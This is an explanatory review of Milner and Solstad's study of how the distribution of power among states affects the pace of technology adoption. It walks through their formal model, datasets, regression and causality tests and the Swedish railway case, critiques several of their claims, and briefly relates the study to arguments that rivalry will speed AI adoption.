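# Milner and Solstad on international competition and technology adoption, and its use in arguments about AI

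## What the study claims and why rivalry might speed adoption

*Technological Change and the International System* (2021) is an article in the journal *World Politics* by Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton University, and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*. Its central claim is that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states than when a few states hold most of it. This claim bears on the common argument that rivalry between the United States and China will push governments to adopt artificial intelligence quickly, although the article is not about AI.

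Milner and Solstad plot yearly growth in the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and computers, from 1820 to 2008. In some periods many countries adopt many technologies unusually fast, a pattern they call a technology wave, while in others adoption is slow almost everywhere. They look for the cause in relations among states. New technology hurts some people at home, who lobby to stop it, and a government gives way to them more readily when it has little to fear from abroad. Milner and Solstad argue that governments have more to fear when power is spread more evenly among states.

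### Adoption is not invention

Technology adoption here means growth in a country's use of a technology per person, whoever uses it. A country can adopt the railway without inventing anything, for example by buying locomotives from England and laying a thousand kilometres of track.

Milner and Solstad study adoption because most countries get most of their technology from abroad. They cite the economist Wolfgang Keller, who found that the seven largest industrialised countries accounted for about 84% of world research and development spending in 1995. In most countries, around 90% or more of the productivity growth from technology comes from foreign sources.

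Milner and Solstad's finding about adoption does not extend to invention. For their twenty technologies, they found no relation between the concentration of power and the pace of invention, so the study does not support the claim that rivalry makes countries invent faster.

### Who resists, and what governments can do

Milner and Solstad draw on the economic historian Joel Mokyr for much of their explanation of why a government might need pressure from abroad to let in a useful technology. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, Mokyr (1997) points out that people who dislike a new technique can decline to buy it, but the market gives them no way to stop others from buying it. Those who expect to lose from the technique therefore turn to parliaments, courts and licensing bodies, and sometimes take to the streets.

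Skilled workers often oppose new techniques more fiercely than the owners of old machines do. Mokyr notes that owners of physical capital seldom fought new techniques, since they could sell their old equipment and buy the new kind, as Lancashire industrialists with water mills did when steam arrived. But an artisan who has spent years learning a trade cannot exchange it for another in middle age. Mokyr interprets the craft guilds of European towns partly as a way to protect such skills. In time, the guilds stopped the techniques of their trades from changing.

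Milner and Solstad write that governments can block a technology through means such as import restrictions, grants of monopoly, prohibitive safety standards and legal rights of action. Governments can also subsidise a technology or build it outright, as many did with railways. Milner and Solstad think the most important factor is often whether the government refrains from putting up barriers. They also rely on an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies diffuse. If that is even roughly right, a change in how governments treat lobbies could greatly speed or slow adoption.

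Domestic reforms can reduce this kind of resistance. According to the summary of Mokyr's work in the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the year he shared the economics prize, Britain's Parliament gave privileged groups fewer chances to block change and gave interest groups a place to compromise. But such reforms happen in one country at a time, so they do not readily explain why adoption would speed up in dozens of countries at once. To explain that, Milner and Solstad need a pressure that affects all of those countries.

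### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of such a pressure is old in international relations. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that states with no authority above them must keep up with one another or suffer. Milner and Solstad use his phrase "evolutionary pressure" to describe how this pushes states to raise their productivity and military strength.

Mokyr reached a similar conclusion from economic history. In *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (1994), he sought to explain the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no nation stays technologically creative for long. He argued that groups who stand to lose from innovation try to manipulate the political system to suppress it, but that where several states compete, a country that lets them succeed puts itself at a disadvantage. In *Creative Forces* (1993), an essay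 for general readers in Reason, he argued that under a single world government, even a benevolent one, economic progress would eventually stop.

The nearest predecessor is the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor. In his 2016 book *The Politics of Innovation*, he argued that leaders will accept the political damage of overriding the losers when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". Milner and Solstad cite Joseph Stalin as a leader who reasoned this way. In 1931 he told his country that it was 50 or 100 years behind and had ten years to catch up or go under. Taylor (2018) also reported, in slides for a talk, that higher levels of external threat went with higher national innovation rates between 1975 and 1995. This is only a correlation, and it concerns innovation rather than adoption, so it supports Milner and Solstad's argument only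 by analogy.

In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) argues that world politics alters the pace of technological change and that technology alters world politics in turn. Milner and Solstad cite a 2001 article of his rather than this one, but the point remains a difficulty for their study, because a country that adopts steel mills and railways early also becomes more powerful.

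Milner and Solstad add a claim about the whole system of states. The insecurity Taylor describes is that of a particular country with particular enemies. Milner and Solstad ask which distribution of power makes governments in general more willing to adopt new technology, and they use the answer to explain how adoption across the world has varied over time. They write that nobody had attempted this before.

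### The formal model

Milner and Solstad model their argument as a game among one country's government, its firms and its consumers. "Firms" stands for whoever opposes the new technology and "consumers" for whoever wants it. The labels are loose, since some firms gain from new technology and some consumers dislike it.

The game begins domestically, with each group promising the government a certain amount of support (money, votes or endorsements) for each level of help the government might give the technology. The government then chooses that level, *s*, between 0 and 1, where values near 0 mean it actively blocks the technology. The groups give the support they promised. Adoption follows, and it is higher when *s* is higher.

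With probability *p*, the country then finds itself in a dispute with another state; otherwise nothing happens. The rival's strength, λ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −γ and γ. Zero is average strength, so a negative λ means the rival is weaker than average. The half-width γ measures how unequal states are. When γ is large, the rival may be much stronger or much weaker than the country, and when γ is small, the two are probably close in strength.

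Each side either escalates or backs down. The country's chance of winning depends on *s* − λ, so support for technology counts directly as strength. Backing down or losing reduces a side's payoff by 1, and fighting reduces both sides' payoffs by a further amount *c*, which is less than one half. Milner and Solstad use "conflict" to mean either open war or a settlement that reflects the balance of strength. Their proof for this stage, in the *Online Appendix*, uses a threshold, Δ. If *s* and λ differ by less than Δ, both sides escalate. If they differ by more, the weaker side backs down because its chance of winning is too small to justify fighting.

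Evenly matched states therefore fight more often in this model. Rivals within Δ of the country occupy a band of width 2Δ out of a total range of 2γ, so a share Δ/γ of disputes escalates, and halving γ doubles that share.

The next step is to find what one more unit of *s* is worth for security. The authors write the expected payoff from disputes as

V(s) = (p / 2γ) × [a(s) + b], where a(s) = s + ∫ Φ(s − λ) dλ and the integral runs from λ = s − Δ to λ = s + Δ.

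Here Φ turns the difference in strength into a probability of winning, and *b* does not depend on *s*. It looks as though *s* enters *a(s)* twice, but the integral does not vary with *s*. Substituting u = s − λ turns it into the integral of Φ(u) from −Δ to Δ, with no *s* left in it. So *a(s)* rises one for one with *s*, and

dV/ds = p / (2γ).

There is a plain way to see why. A little more strength moves the whole band of evenly matched rivals upward. The country fights as many rivals as before, on the same odds. At the top, however, a thin slice of rivals can no longer force it to back down, and at the bottom an equal slice now backs down to it. On balance it swaps a few cases that cost 1 for a few that cost nothing. The chance that a rival falls in such a slice is proportional to 1/(2γ), and a dispute occurs with probability *p*. The cost of fighting, *c*, drops out altogether. (All this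 requires the band to lie inside the range from −γ to γ.)

Milner and Solstad call the ratio p/γ the competitiveness of the international system and write it as τ, so the security value of an extra unit of *s* is τ/2. They also state in their manuscript that V increases with τ. That cannot be right when τ rises because *p* does, since every payoff in a dispute is zero or negative and more disputes therefore make the country worse off. This error does not affect the main result, which depends only on the marginal value of *s*.

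The last step of the model returns to domestic politics. Firms and consumers also suffer when their country loses a dispute, so each group takes its own security into account when deciding what to promise the government. Milner and Solstad use a standard result on lobbying from Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman to show that the government behaves as if it were maximising 3V(s) plus the two groups' direct gains or losses from the technology. V(s) is multiplied by 3 because it is counted once each for the government, the firms and the consumers.

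### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from the article. Suppose the domestic groups' combined marginal benefit from *s*, leaving security aside, is 0.1 − *s*. With no foreign threat the government would stop at *s* = 0.1. Adding three times the security value gives the condition 3p/(2γ) + 0.1 − s = 0, and so

s* = 0.1 + 1.5p/γ.

| Chance of a dispute, *p* | Spread of strength, γ | Security value of one more unit of *s* | Chosen support, *s** |
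|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Halving the spread of strength, with *p* fixed at 0.2, raises the government's support from 0.25 to 0.40. (For γ = 1, the threshold Δ must be no more than 0.6.) Only a third of that increase, 0.05, comes from the government's own fear of losing a dispute. The rest comes through lobbying, because firms now have less reason to oppose the technology and consumers more reason to back it. The size of the effect therefore depends on the questionable assumption that domestic groups care about a foreign defeat as much as the government does. If they did not care at all, support would rise only from 0.15 to 0.20.

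The last row of the table has the same outcome as the second with no change in the distribution of power, because the chance of a dispute, *p*, has doubled while γ has stayed the same. The two quantities are separate in the model, so a tense rivalry can raise *p* while every state keeps the same share of power. The study's main statistical measure, a yearly index of how unevenly states hold power, corresponds to γ.

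Milner and Solstad think the two move together because a more even distribution of power leads to more disputes. Their appendix offers some support: over 189 years, lower concentration goes with more militarised disputes worldwide. But the number of disputes can rise simply because there are more states. When they instead use the share of states entering a dispute, concentration accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

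Milner and Solstad connect γ to real measures of concentration by calculating the expected sum of states' squared power shares. With *n* states of average strength θ, it equals 1/n + γ²/(3nθ²), which rises with γ. This step is sound for systems that fit the model's assumptions, but those assumptions are restrictive. If strength is distributed uniformly and cannot be negative, the strongest state can hold at most twice the average share. A world with two superpowers far above everyone else does not fit that distribution, so for such a world the model provides an intuition more than a derivation.

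### Hypotheses and scope

The authors draw three hypotheses from the model:

- **Hypothesis 1.** The less concentrated power is, the faster a given country adopts a given technology in a given year.
- **Hypothesis 2.** The less concentrated power is, the faster adoption runs on average across the world.
- **Hypothesis 3.** In the short term, changes in concentration Granger-cause changes in adoption, meaning that past concentration helps to predict adoption beyond what past adoption already predicts. Case studies should also show the one leading to the other, and the authors examine Sweden's first railways for this purpose.

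Because Hypothesis 3 is limited to the short term, Milner and Solstad do not rule out Drezner's point that adoption reshapes the distribution of power over a longer period. They expect only that, for most countries, the international change comes before adoption.

Milner and Solstad's theory concerns a pressure that rises and falls for all countries together. They say explicitly that they do not try to explain why some countries adopt technology faster than others, or why some technologies spread faster than others. Other researchers have studied the differences between countries, looking at wealth, regime type, education and many other factors. Milner and Solstad also set aside whether a small state with strong neighbours adopts faster than a sheltered one. Comparisons of that kind are closer to Taylor's theory.

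## Reading the measures and the main results

Milner and Solstad test their model using measures of how fast each country's use of each technology grew and how unevenly power was distributed among states each year. Both measures are easy to misread, and the meaning of the main result depends on them.

### What counts as adoption

Most of the adoption figures come from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, or CHAT. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *The CHAT Dataset*, describe it as covering about 104 technologies in 161 countries from 1800 to 2003. Milner and Solstad added about 16,000 observations from since 1990. An observation is one technology in one country in one year, such as tractors in Peru in 1964. Their tests include nearly 160 countries.

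Milner and Solstad use twenty of CHAT's technologies, the same set that Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg used in *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* (2013). Eight are in transport: railway track, rail passengers, rail freight, ships, cars, trucks, air passengers and air freight. Six are in communication: telegrams, telephones, radios, televisions, mobile phones and internet users. The other six are tractors, electricity, computers, cash machines and two processes for making steel. None of the twenty is a weapon, and they cover fewer than twenty separate inventions because three are for railways and two are for aviation.

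The data count all users together, although readers sometimes take the study to be about how quickly governments adopt technology. In Comin and Hobijn's definitions, the tractor series is the number of wheel and crawler tractors used in agriculture, and the mobile phone series is the number of people who use one. The air travel series covers passengers on scheduled flights by airlines registered in the country. The computer total includes ministries' computers, but nobody can separate them from the rest. So the study is no evidence that ministries or armies take up new tools faster when power is less concentrated. None of the twenty series records government policy either, and Milner and Solstad write that they would need finer data to connect government choices to changes in the system.

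The outcome in their tests is the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person:

adoption growth = log(units this year / population this year) − log(units last year / population last year)

For small changes this is nearly the same as percentage growth. If a country goes from 50 telephones per thousand people to 52.5, use has grown by 5% and the formula gives 0.049. Because the units cancel, growth in kilometres of track can be compared with growth in numbers of telephones. But going from one telephone per million people to two then counts as much as going from 100 per thousand to 200. Across some 90,000 observations the average is 0.04, or about 4% a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.14. In the most extreme case, use per person grew about twentyfold in one year.

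This measure mixes the arrival of a technology with its later spread. In Milner and Solstad's data, faster adoption may mean that a country is getting its first telephones or that a country with millions of them is adding more, so the measure can't be used to tell how soon a technology first reaches a country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate arrival from spread for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They estimate that a technology took 42 years on average to reach a country after its invention. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened.

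The twenty technologies also mix things people use at home with things firms use to produce, so a single estimate for all twenty averages over both kinds. *Technology and Development*, Kenny and Yang's later extension of CHAT, finds that countries have converged strongly in their use of consumer technologies, but more slowly and partially in production technologies.

Milner and Solstad end each series once the technology is outdated, which they date to the year when use starts to fall in the country that uses it most. Without this rule, the fall in telegrams after the telephone spread would look like a failure to adopt. Comin and Hobijn suggest several other cut-offs, including a separate one for each country at its own peak. Because Milner and Solstad use a single date set by the leading country, their data leave out any growth that continues in poorer countries after that date.

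### How unevenly states hold power

The power data come from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to compile figures on wars and states since 1816. Its Composite Index of National Capabilities, or CINC, combines six resources: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each resource, the project divides a state's amount by the world total for that year, and the state's CINC score is the plain average of the six shares. In an example from the project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), a state with shares of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 7.6% has a score of 3.1%.

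CINC measures size. It has no component for income per head, nuclear weapons or the quality of a country's technology, and it counts a soldier the same in every army. The Correlates of War Project calls this last assumption "sometimes questionable". CINC also partly overlaps with the adoption data, since steel and electricity are among the twenty technologies, but the main result holds when Milner and Solstad leave steel and energy out of the index. They used the fifth edition of the data. The current release, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, goes up to 2022, so a reader can calculate the concentration of power for years after the study ends.

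From the CINC scores Milner and Solstad calculate SYSCON, short for system concentration, for each year:

SYSCON = √[ (Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) ]

πᵢ is state *i*'s share of power, *n* is the number of states, and Σπᵢ² is the sum of the squared shares. The formula comes from Ray and Singer, who define it in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* as the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible with that number of states. It is 0 when all states have equal shares and 1 when one state has all the power. Squaring the shares gives large ones most of the weight.

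Five imaginary states show how the index behaves.

| Shares of power | Sum of squared shares | SYSCON |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 20% | 0.200 | 0 |
| Four at 22.5%, one at 10% | 0.2125 | 0.125 |
| Two at 40%, three at about 6.7% | 0.333 | 0.41 |
| One at 60%, four at 10% | 0.400 | 0.50 |

For the two-power system in the third row, subtracting 1/5 from 0.333 leaves 0.133. Dividing by 4/5 gives 0.167, and the square root of that is 0.41.

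A world with two dominant powers therefore counts as concentrated on this index, even if they are fierce rivals. A move to two powers can raise or lower SYSCON, depending on the starting point. If a second power catches up with a single dominant one, the index falls from 0.50 to 0.41, and the theory predicts faster adoption. If two of four roughly equal states pull ahead of the others, the index rises from 0.125 to 0.41, and the theory predicts slower adoption.

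The index can also have the same value for very different distributions of power. One state with 52.7% and four with about 11.8% each would give 0.41, the same as two equal giants. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, separates concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and finds that the effect of each on war depends on the level of the other. He also finds that war is most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration, which fits poorly with a theory in which a lower index always means more pressure on governments.

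SYSCON also changes with the number of states. If five new states with almost no power joined the five equal ones in the first row, the index would rise from 0 to about 0.33, though nothing had changed among the original five. Ray and Singer intended this, since a smaller fraction of states would now hold the same power. But it means the index can rise when many small countries become independent, even if nothing shifts among the great powers.

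The actual index stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 over the whole period, a much narrower range than in these examples. Its largest increases came after peaks in war.

### The main estimate

Milner and Solstad test their first hypothesis with a linear regression, which finds the straight-line relationship that best fits the data while holding other measured factors constant. In their main model, those factors are war and civil war in the previous year, the country's political regime, and its distance from countries that already use the technology. The coefficient on SYSCON, estimated from 82,567 observations, is −0.336. This is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit increase in SYSCON. SYSCON never moves by a whole unit, so a typical change of one standard deviation, 0.04, is a more useful measure. An increase of that size goes with growth that is lower by 1.34 percentage points a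 year (0.336 × 0.04 = 0.0134).

A fall in SYSCON from its average of 0.28 to 0.24 goes with adoption growth of 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, which is about 31% faster. At the higher rate, use per person doubles in a little over twelve years instead of a little over sixteen. If the estimate reflects cause and effect, that is a large difference for a modest shift in power.

The standard error of the coefficient, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, is 0.029. The estimate is more than eleven times as large, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but this overstates the precision. Milner and Solstad allow for the similarity between successive years of one technology in one country, but not for the fact that all countries share the same SYSCON value in any given year. The 82,567 observations therefore contain fewer than 200 different values of SYSCON, the most important variable.

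Using growth rates removes lasting differences between countries in the level of technology, so it does not matter that Norway has always had more telephones than Nepal. Lasting differences in speed remain, because the equation in the article has a single intercept for all countries and technologies, and some technologies spread much faster than others. If the fast ones happened to arrive in years when power was less concentrated, some of that speed would show up in the SYSCON coefficient.

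About 91% of the observations come from countries that were not major powers, and at least 83% come from the twentieth century. The estimate therefore mostly describes how such countries adopted technology in that century, and is much less informative about the major powers.

### Comparison with other influences

Milner and Solstad report that a one-standard-deviation change in SYSCON has a larger effect than the same relative change in regime type, war or civil war. The last column below shows their coefficients multiplied by the standard deviations they report. The figures for regime type and neighbours' spending are rough because the article gives those coefficients to only three decimal places.

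| Factor | Coefficient | One standard deviation | Size of effect, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| System concentration | −0.336 | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| Distance from users of the technology | −0.041 | 0.90 | 3.7 |
| Regime type (−10 to 10, higher is more democratic) | 0.001 | 7.11 | 0.7 |
| Growth in neighbours' military spending | 0.001 | 2.36 | 0.2 |
| Civil war in the previous year | −0.007 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
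| War in the previous year | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The ranking of these effects depends partly on the unit of comparison. Wars are rare, so one standard deviation is only a fraction of the difference between war and peace. A country that had a civil war the year before adopted technology about 0.7 percentage points more slowly, roughly half the effect of the shift in SYSCON. The estimate for wars between states is too uncertain in the main model to distinguish from zero. A change from the most autocratic score to the most democratic would be associated with about 2 points more growth, which is more than the effect of SYSCON.

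Milner and Solstad's plotted comparison leaves out distance, which by their own measure matters nearly three times as much as concentration. This fits Comin and colleagues' finding that technology spreads more slowly to places far from the leading adopters. Because Milner and Solstad subtract each year's world average from the distance measure, it can help explain why one country is ahead of another in a given year but not why adoption speeds up worldwide. Distance therefore doesn't compete with SYSCON as an explanation of technology waves.

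Milner and Solstad use neighbours' military spending to test whether the pressure is really local. The measure combines the growth in spending by adjacent countries and by the great powers, with nearer great powers weighted more heavily. Adding it to the model barely changes the SYSCON coefficient, from −0.336 to −0.334. Adding income per head as well gives −0.333. They leave income out of the main model because technology raises income, so holding income constant would hide part of what they want to measure.

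### The world-level test

The second hypothesis is about the average pace of adoption across the world, so Milner and Solstad combine all countries and technologies into one average for each year, which leaves 188 observations. This gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, because each value of SYSCON now counts only once. But it also gives a year in the 1830s the same weight as one in the 1990s, though the early averages are based on far fewer countries and technologies.

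The coefficient is −0.352, close to the country-level figure, and its standard error rises to 0.049. SYSCON alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the yearly pace of adoption, compared with the 9% of variation that the whole country-level model explains. The difference is mostly due to averaging, which removes variation specific to particular countries and technologies. The 40% measures how closely the two series move together and does not mean that competition caused 40% of adoption.

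When Milner and Solstad add the world's average democracy score, the SYSCON coefficient shrinks to −0.225, and the two factors together account for 64% of the variation. A fall of 0.04 in SYSCON then goes with about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year, down from 1.4. The coefficient shrinks because power tended to be less concentrated in years with more democracy, so the SYSCON coefficient in the simpler model includes some of democracy's association with growth. For the world as a whole, −0.225 is the safer figure to cite.

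## Judging whether competition causes faster adoption

Adoption was faster in years when power was less concentrated, but this alone is not evidence that one caused the other. Milner and Solstad write in their abstract that changes in concentration have a "temporally causal effect" on adoption. The phrase is easy to misread because it refers to Granger causality, which is about order in time. In the article itself, they concede that untangling cause and effect between such broad concepts "will always be fraught with difficulty".

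There appears to be no published replication or critique of the study, so the main evidence on this question is Milner and Solstad's own further tests, most of which are in the online appendix. The data are public in the Harvard Dataverse, so anyone can rerun the models.

### One value of concentration a year

The main model's standard errors do not account for all countries sharing one SYSCON value in a given year. If a worldwide boom sped up the spread of tractors in Peru and telephones in France in the same year, the model would count one event many times. Also grouping the observations by year would be a simple check, but Milner and Solstad's appendix has no model that does this.

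The test on 188 yearly averages avoids this problem, and its coefficient of −0.352 is still seven times its standard error. But successive years are not independent either. World adoption in one year is much like adoption the year before, and SYSCON drifts slowly without returning to a fixed level. Two series that change this slowly can move together for decades by chance.

One remedy is to add last year's adoption to the model:

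adoption growth = constant + β × SYSCON + ρ × last year's adoption growth.

The estimate of β is then −0.066 (standard error 0.031), and ρ is 0.809. The coefficient has shrunk by four fifths and is only about twice its standard error.

Someone who wanted to dismiss the study could stop there, but −0.066 is only the effect in the first year. If SYSCON stays lower, the second year keeps 0.809 of the first year's gain and adds a new gain of its own, and so on. The total approaches

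−0.066 / (1 − 0.809) ≈ −0.35,

which is almost exactly the original figure. A lasting fall in SYSCON of 0.04, one standard deviation, would raise growth by about 0.26 percentage points in the first year. It would reach half its full effect after a little over three years and come close to 1.4 points after about a decade. Adding the world's average democracy score gives −0.071 and 0.682, for a long-run effect of −0.22, again close to the estimate without last year's adoption.

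The estimated effect is therefore about the same size as in the simpler model, but much less precise. Even if 0.809 were exactly right, the standard error of the long-run figure would be 0.031/0.191, or about 0.16, more than three times the 0.049 in the simpler model. A 95% range would run from roughly −0.03 to −0.66, which better reflects what 188 years of data can establish.

Milner and Solstad also fit an error-correction model, which separates the effect of a brief change in concentration from that of a lasting one. For the world as a whole, the effect of a lasting change is −0.340 (standard error 0.159), very close to the figures just derived. The effect of a brief change is −0.586 (0.289). As Milner and Solstad acknowledge, the model also implies that adoption overshoots its new level and then falls back. That is an odd pattern for technologies such as railways and telephones.

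At the level of countries and technologies, the same method gives no significant short-run effect (0.411, with a standard error of 0.823) but a lasting one of −7.154 (0.920). The lasting effect is hard to take literally because, on the scale of the other models, a shift of 0.04 in SYSCON would change growth by 29 percentage points a year. The estimate is informative about direction at most. The lack of a significant short-run effect also fits poorly with the third hypothesis, which is explicitly about the short term. The study better supports claims about changes in the distribution of power that last for years than claims about temporary ones.

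The SYSCON coefficient shrinks when Milner and Solstad account for other things that changed over these two centuries. Adding worldwide military spending to the yearly model shrinks it from −0.352 to −0.193. When they add the number of the twenty technologies invented each year, it is −0.202, and in a version based on 104 civil and military technologies it is −0.108. All of these remain statistically significant. The theory predicts that competition raises military spending, so controlling for spending may remove part of competition's real effect. Milner and Solstad report no model that includes democracy, military spending and invention together.

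### Whether technology changes power instead

Drezner's point that technology also alters world politics applies fairly strongly to SYSCON, because the index is built from things that technology produces. Suppose a dozen poorer countries electrify and build steel mills. Their shares of world resources rise and concentration falls. The data then show fast adoption alongside low concentration, even though the adoption caused the fall in concentration.

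The Granger tests address this by forecasting in both directions, adoption from past SYSCON and SYSCON from past adoption. A larger number in the table means a bigger improvement in the forecast, and the last column gives the usual 5% threshold for significance.

| Past years used | SYSCON predicting adoption | Adoption predicting SYSCON | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.72 | 0.80 | 3.84 |
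| 2 | 16.40 | 3.25 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 25.35 | 6.23 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 24.80 | 4.42 | 9.49 |

Past concentration clearly helps to predict adoption. When Milner and Solstad adjust both series for war, civil war and regime type, the figures in the first column fall to between 9 and 14, which is still significant. The evidence against the reverse, that past adoption helps to predict concentration, is slightly less clear-cut than the "No" in the article's table, since 6.23 is just below the looser 10% threshold of 6.25. But the adjusted figures for that direction are all about 2 or less.

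These results make it unlikely that the association arises only because adoption changes the distribution of power within a few years. They don't rule out a third factor that changes concentration first and adoption later, and recovery from war is a plausible one. SYSCON's largest spikes came after wars, when the losers' economies were in ruins. As those countries rebuilt, their shares of world resources rose and concentration fell, and they also bought trucks, tractors and telephones. All of this could have happened even if no government was considering the balance of power.

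Milner and Solstad test part of this idea by marking the five years after each world war. Adoption ran 2.4 percentage points faster in those years. With them marked, the SYSCON coefficient in the main model grows in magnitude, from −0.336 to −0.377, which counts against the simplest version of the recovery story. But five years is a short window for rebuilding Europe and Japan after 1945.

Milner and Solstad also rebuild the index in two ways. The first leaves out steel and energy, and the coefficient is −0.382. This version still includes urban population and military spending, which industrialisation tends to raise. The second calculates each country's index from all the other countries, so that Sweden's own growth, for example, cannot affect the figure used for Sweden. The coefficient is then −0.317. This deals with feedback from a single country, but if a dozen countries industrialise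 together, each one's index still includes the other eleven.

The last statistical tool is the instrumental variable, a stand-in that should influence the outcome only through the suspected cause. In the yearly data, Milner and Solstad use past adoption as the instrument for SYSCON, and the coefficient more than doubles to −0.751. This is valid only if past adoption affects present adoption solely through concentration, which is very hard to believe when, in their own model, this year's adoption follows last year's at a rate of 0.809. A standard check on the instruments finds no problem, but it mostly tests whether several instruments agree, and past values of the same series could all share the same flaw. This estimate deserves little weight, and Milner and Solstad go too far when they conclude in the appendix that such checks "should address any endogeneity concerns".

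A related model for countries and technologies is more useful because it uses year-to-year changes within each series. This removes the lasting differences between fast-spreading and slow-spreading technologies that remain in the main model. The coefficient is −0.283, or −0.181 with income and neighbours' military spending included, so lasting differences between technologies probably account for some but not all of the main estimate.

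### Other ways to measure concentration

A finding about the distribution of power should not depend on one formula, so Milner and Solstad also try the share of world resources held by the four strongest states, a type of measure economists use for industry concentration. The results agree with those from SYSCON, and in the yearly data this measure by itself accounts for 54% of the variation in adoption, against 40% for SYSCON. It also helps with the worry that SYSCON rises whenever many small states become independent, since new states with almost no power barely change the share of the top four.

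Their other alternative measure, which they devised themselves, is the number of possible great-power coalitions. A coalition counts if its members together hold at least half of all the great powers' resources and would fall below half if any one member left. Three equal powers can form three such coalitions, one for each pair. If one power has 60% and two have 20% each, the only coalition is the strongest power by itself. More coalitions should mean more competition and faster adoption.

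This holds in the main model, where the coefficient is 0.003 for each extra coalition. In the yearly data, the coefficient is 0.002 with no controls, but zero to three decimal places when the model includes either democracy or last year's adoption. It is also zero in the model of year-to-year changes within each series.

The count may be noisy, since it can jump when a state joins the official list of great powers, as the United States did in 1898 and China in 1950. But it is also the only one of the measures that covers just the balance among the great powers. Its weak results suggest that adoption is faster when the strongest states have a smaller lead over everyone else, and that an even balance among the great powers may matter less.

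### Major powers and particular technologies

The main estimate comes mostly from smaller countries, for which the coefficient is −0.345 with a standard error of 0.029. For major powers it is −0.267 with a standard error of 0.107, from 7,193 observations. The 95% range for major powers runs from about −0.06 to −0.48, so a fall of 0.04 in SYSCON could accompany between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points of extra growth a year. The data do not show that major powers respond differently from other countries, but they give only a rough idea of how strongly major powers respond. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because these standard errors also ignore the fact that all countries share the same SYSCON value in a given year.

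The coefficient varies less when the countries and years are divided in other ways. It is −0.291 in Europe, −0.336 outside Europe and −0.270 from 1900 to 2000.

If governments adopt technology to withstand foreign pressure, concentration should matter less for technologies that don't help in a dispute. Milner and Solstad test this by leaving out televisions and cash machines, which they judge the least useful of the twenty. The result strengthens by about 20%, as they predicted. Their other exclusions, run as robustness checks, fit that explanation less well.

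| Technologies left out | SYSCON coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | −0.336 |
| Televisions and cash machines | −0.404 |
| Industrial technologies | −0.349 |
| Railways | −0.239 |
| Communications | −0.209 |
| Transport other than railways | −0.465 |

Leaving out transport other than railways strengthens the result even more than leaving out televisions and cash machines. But this group includes trucks, which Milner and Solstad name as a technology that helps in a dispute, so by their reasoning leaving it out should have moved the coefficient towards zero. Timing could explain the whole pattern, since each technology spread in particular decades, and leaving one out changes which decades carry the most weight. The test with televisions and cash machines therefore only weakly supports the security mechanism.

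Milner and Solstad's argument has somewhat better support in models that replace SYSCON with direct measures of conflict. Adoption was faster in years with more wars, more militarised disputes and more military spending. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of states entering a dispute is associated with about 0.4 points of extra growth. These results are evidence about the chance of a dispute, *p* in their formal model, more than about the distribution of power.

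### Sweden's first railways

None of these statistics can show why a government changed its policy, so Milner and Solstad turn to Sweden, where the state decided in 1854 to build the main railway lines after decades of refusing to pay for any.

In 1845 Count Adolf Eugène von Rosen obtained royal permission to build a Swedish railway network with private English money. He could not raise enough, and a second attempt in 1847–48 also failed. The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, had been debating and rejecting state funding for more than a quarter of a century. The Göta Canal, an earlier public project, had been expensive and unprofitable. The opposition to railways was much like the resistance Mokyr describes. Some opponents warned that railways would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political consequences of industrialisation. According to *A History of Sweden*, others claimed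 that trains could run only in summer, or worried that innkeepers and carters would lose their living.

The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, eventually setting Russia against Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire. The Riksdag met in late November. Foreign affairs dominated its sessions, and it then agreed that the state should build the trunk railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the funding as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications and argued that they were too important to separate from the state.

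Milner and Solstad argue that the members already knew trains could carry troops, but that defence had become more urgent. Speakers treated the military use of trains as obvious, and nobody disputed it. Milner and Solstad also cite a Danish military report, which they date to 1834 in their manuscript but to 1854 in the published reference list. They quote the historian Lena Andersson-Skog, who finds it "clear beyond any doubt" that defence interests contributed to the decision.

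In 1855 the Swedish government gave Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's mechanical corps, extraordinary powers to plan and build the state railways, and the first line opened on 1 December 1856. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

Politicians also had motives other than defence. Berger (2016) recounts in *Engines of Growth* that they wanted state control to guarantee the movement of mail as well as troops, and that they expected private companies to lay out the network badly. Repeated attempts to borrow the money within Sweden had failed, which left the state as the obvious borrower abroad. Gripenstedt also argued that the state had no better way to help industry than to build railways. Järnvägens museum's *Sweden falling behind* explains the decision without mentioning the war. It says that the private money never came and the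 government lost patience.

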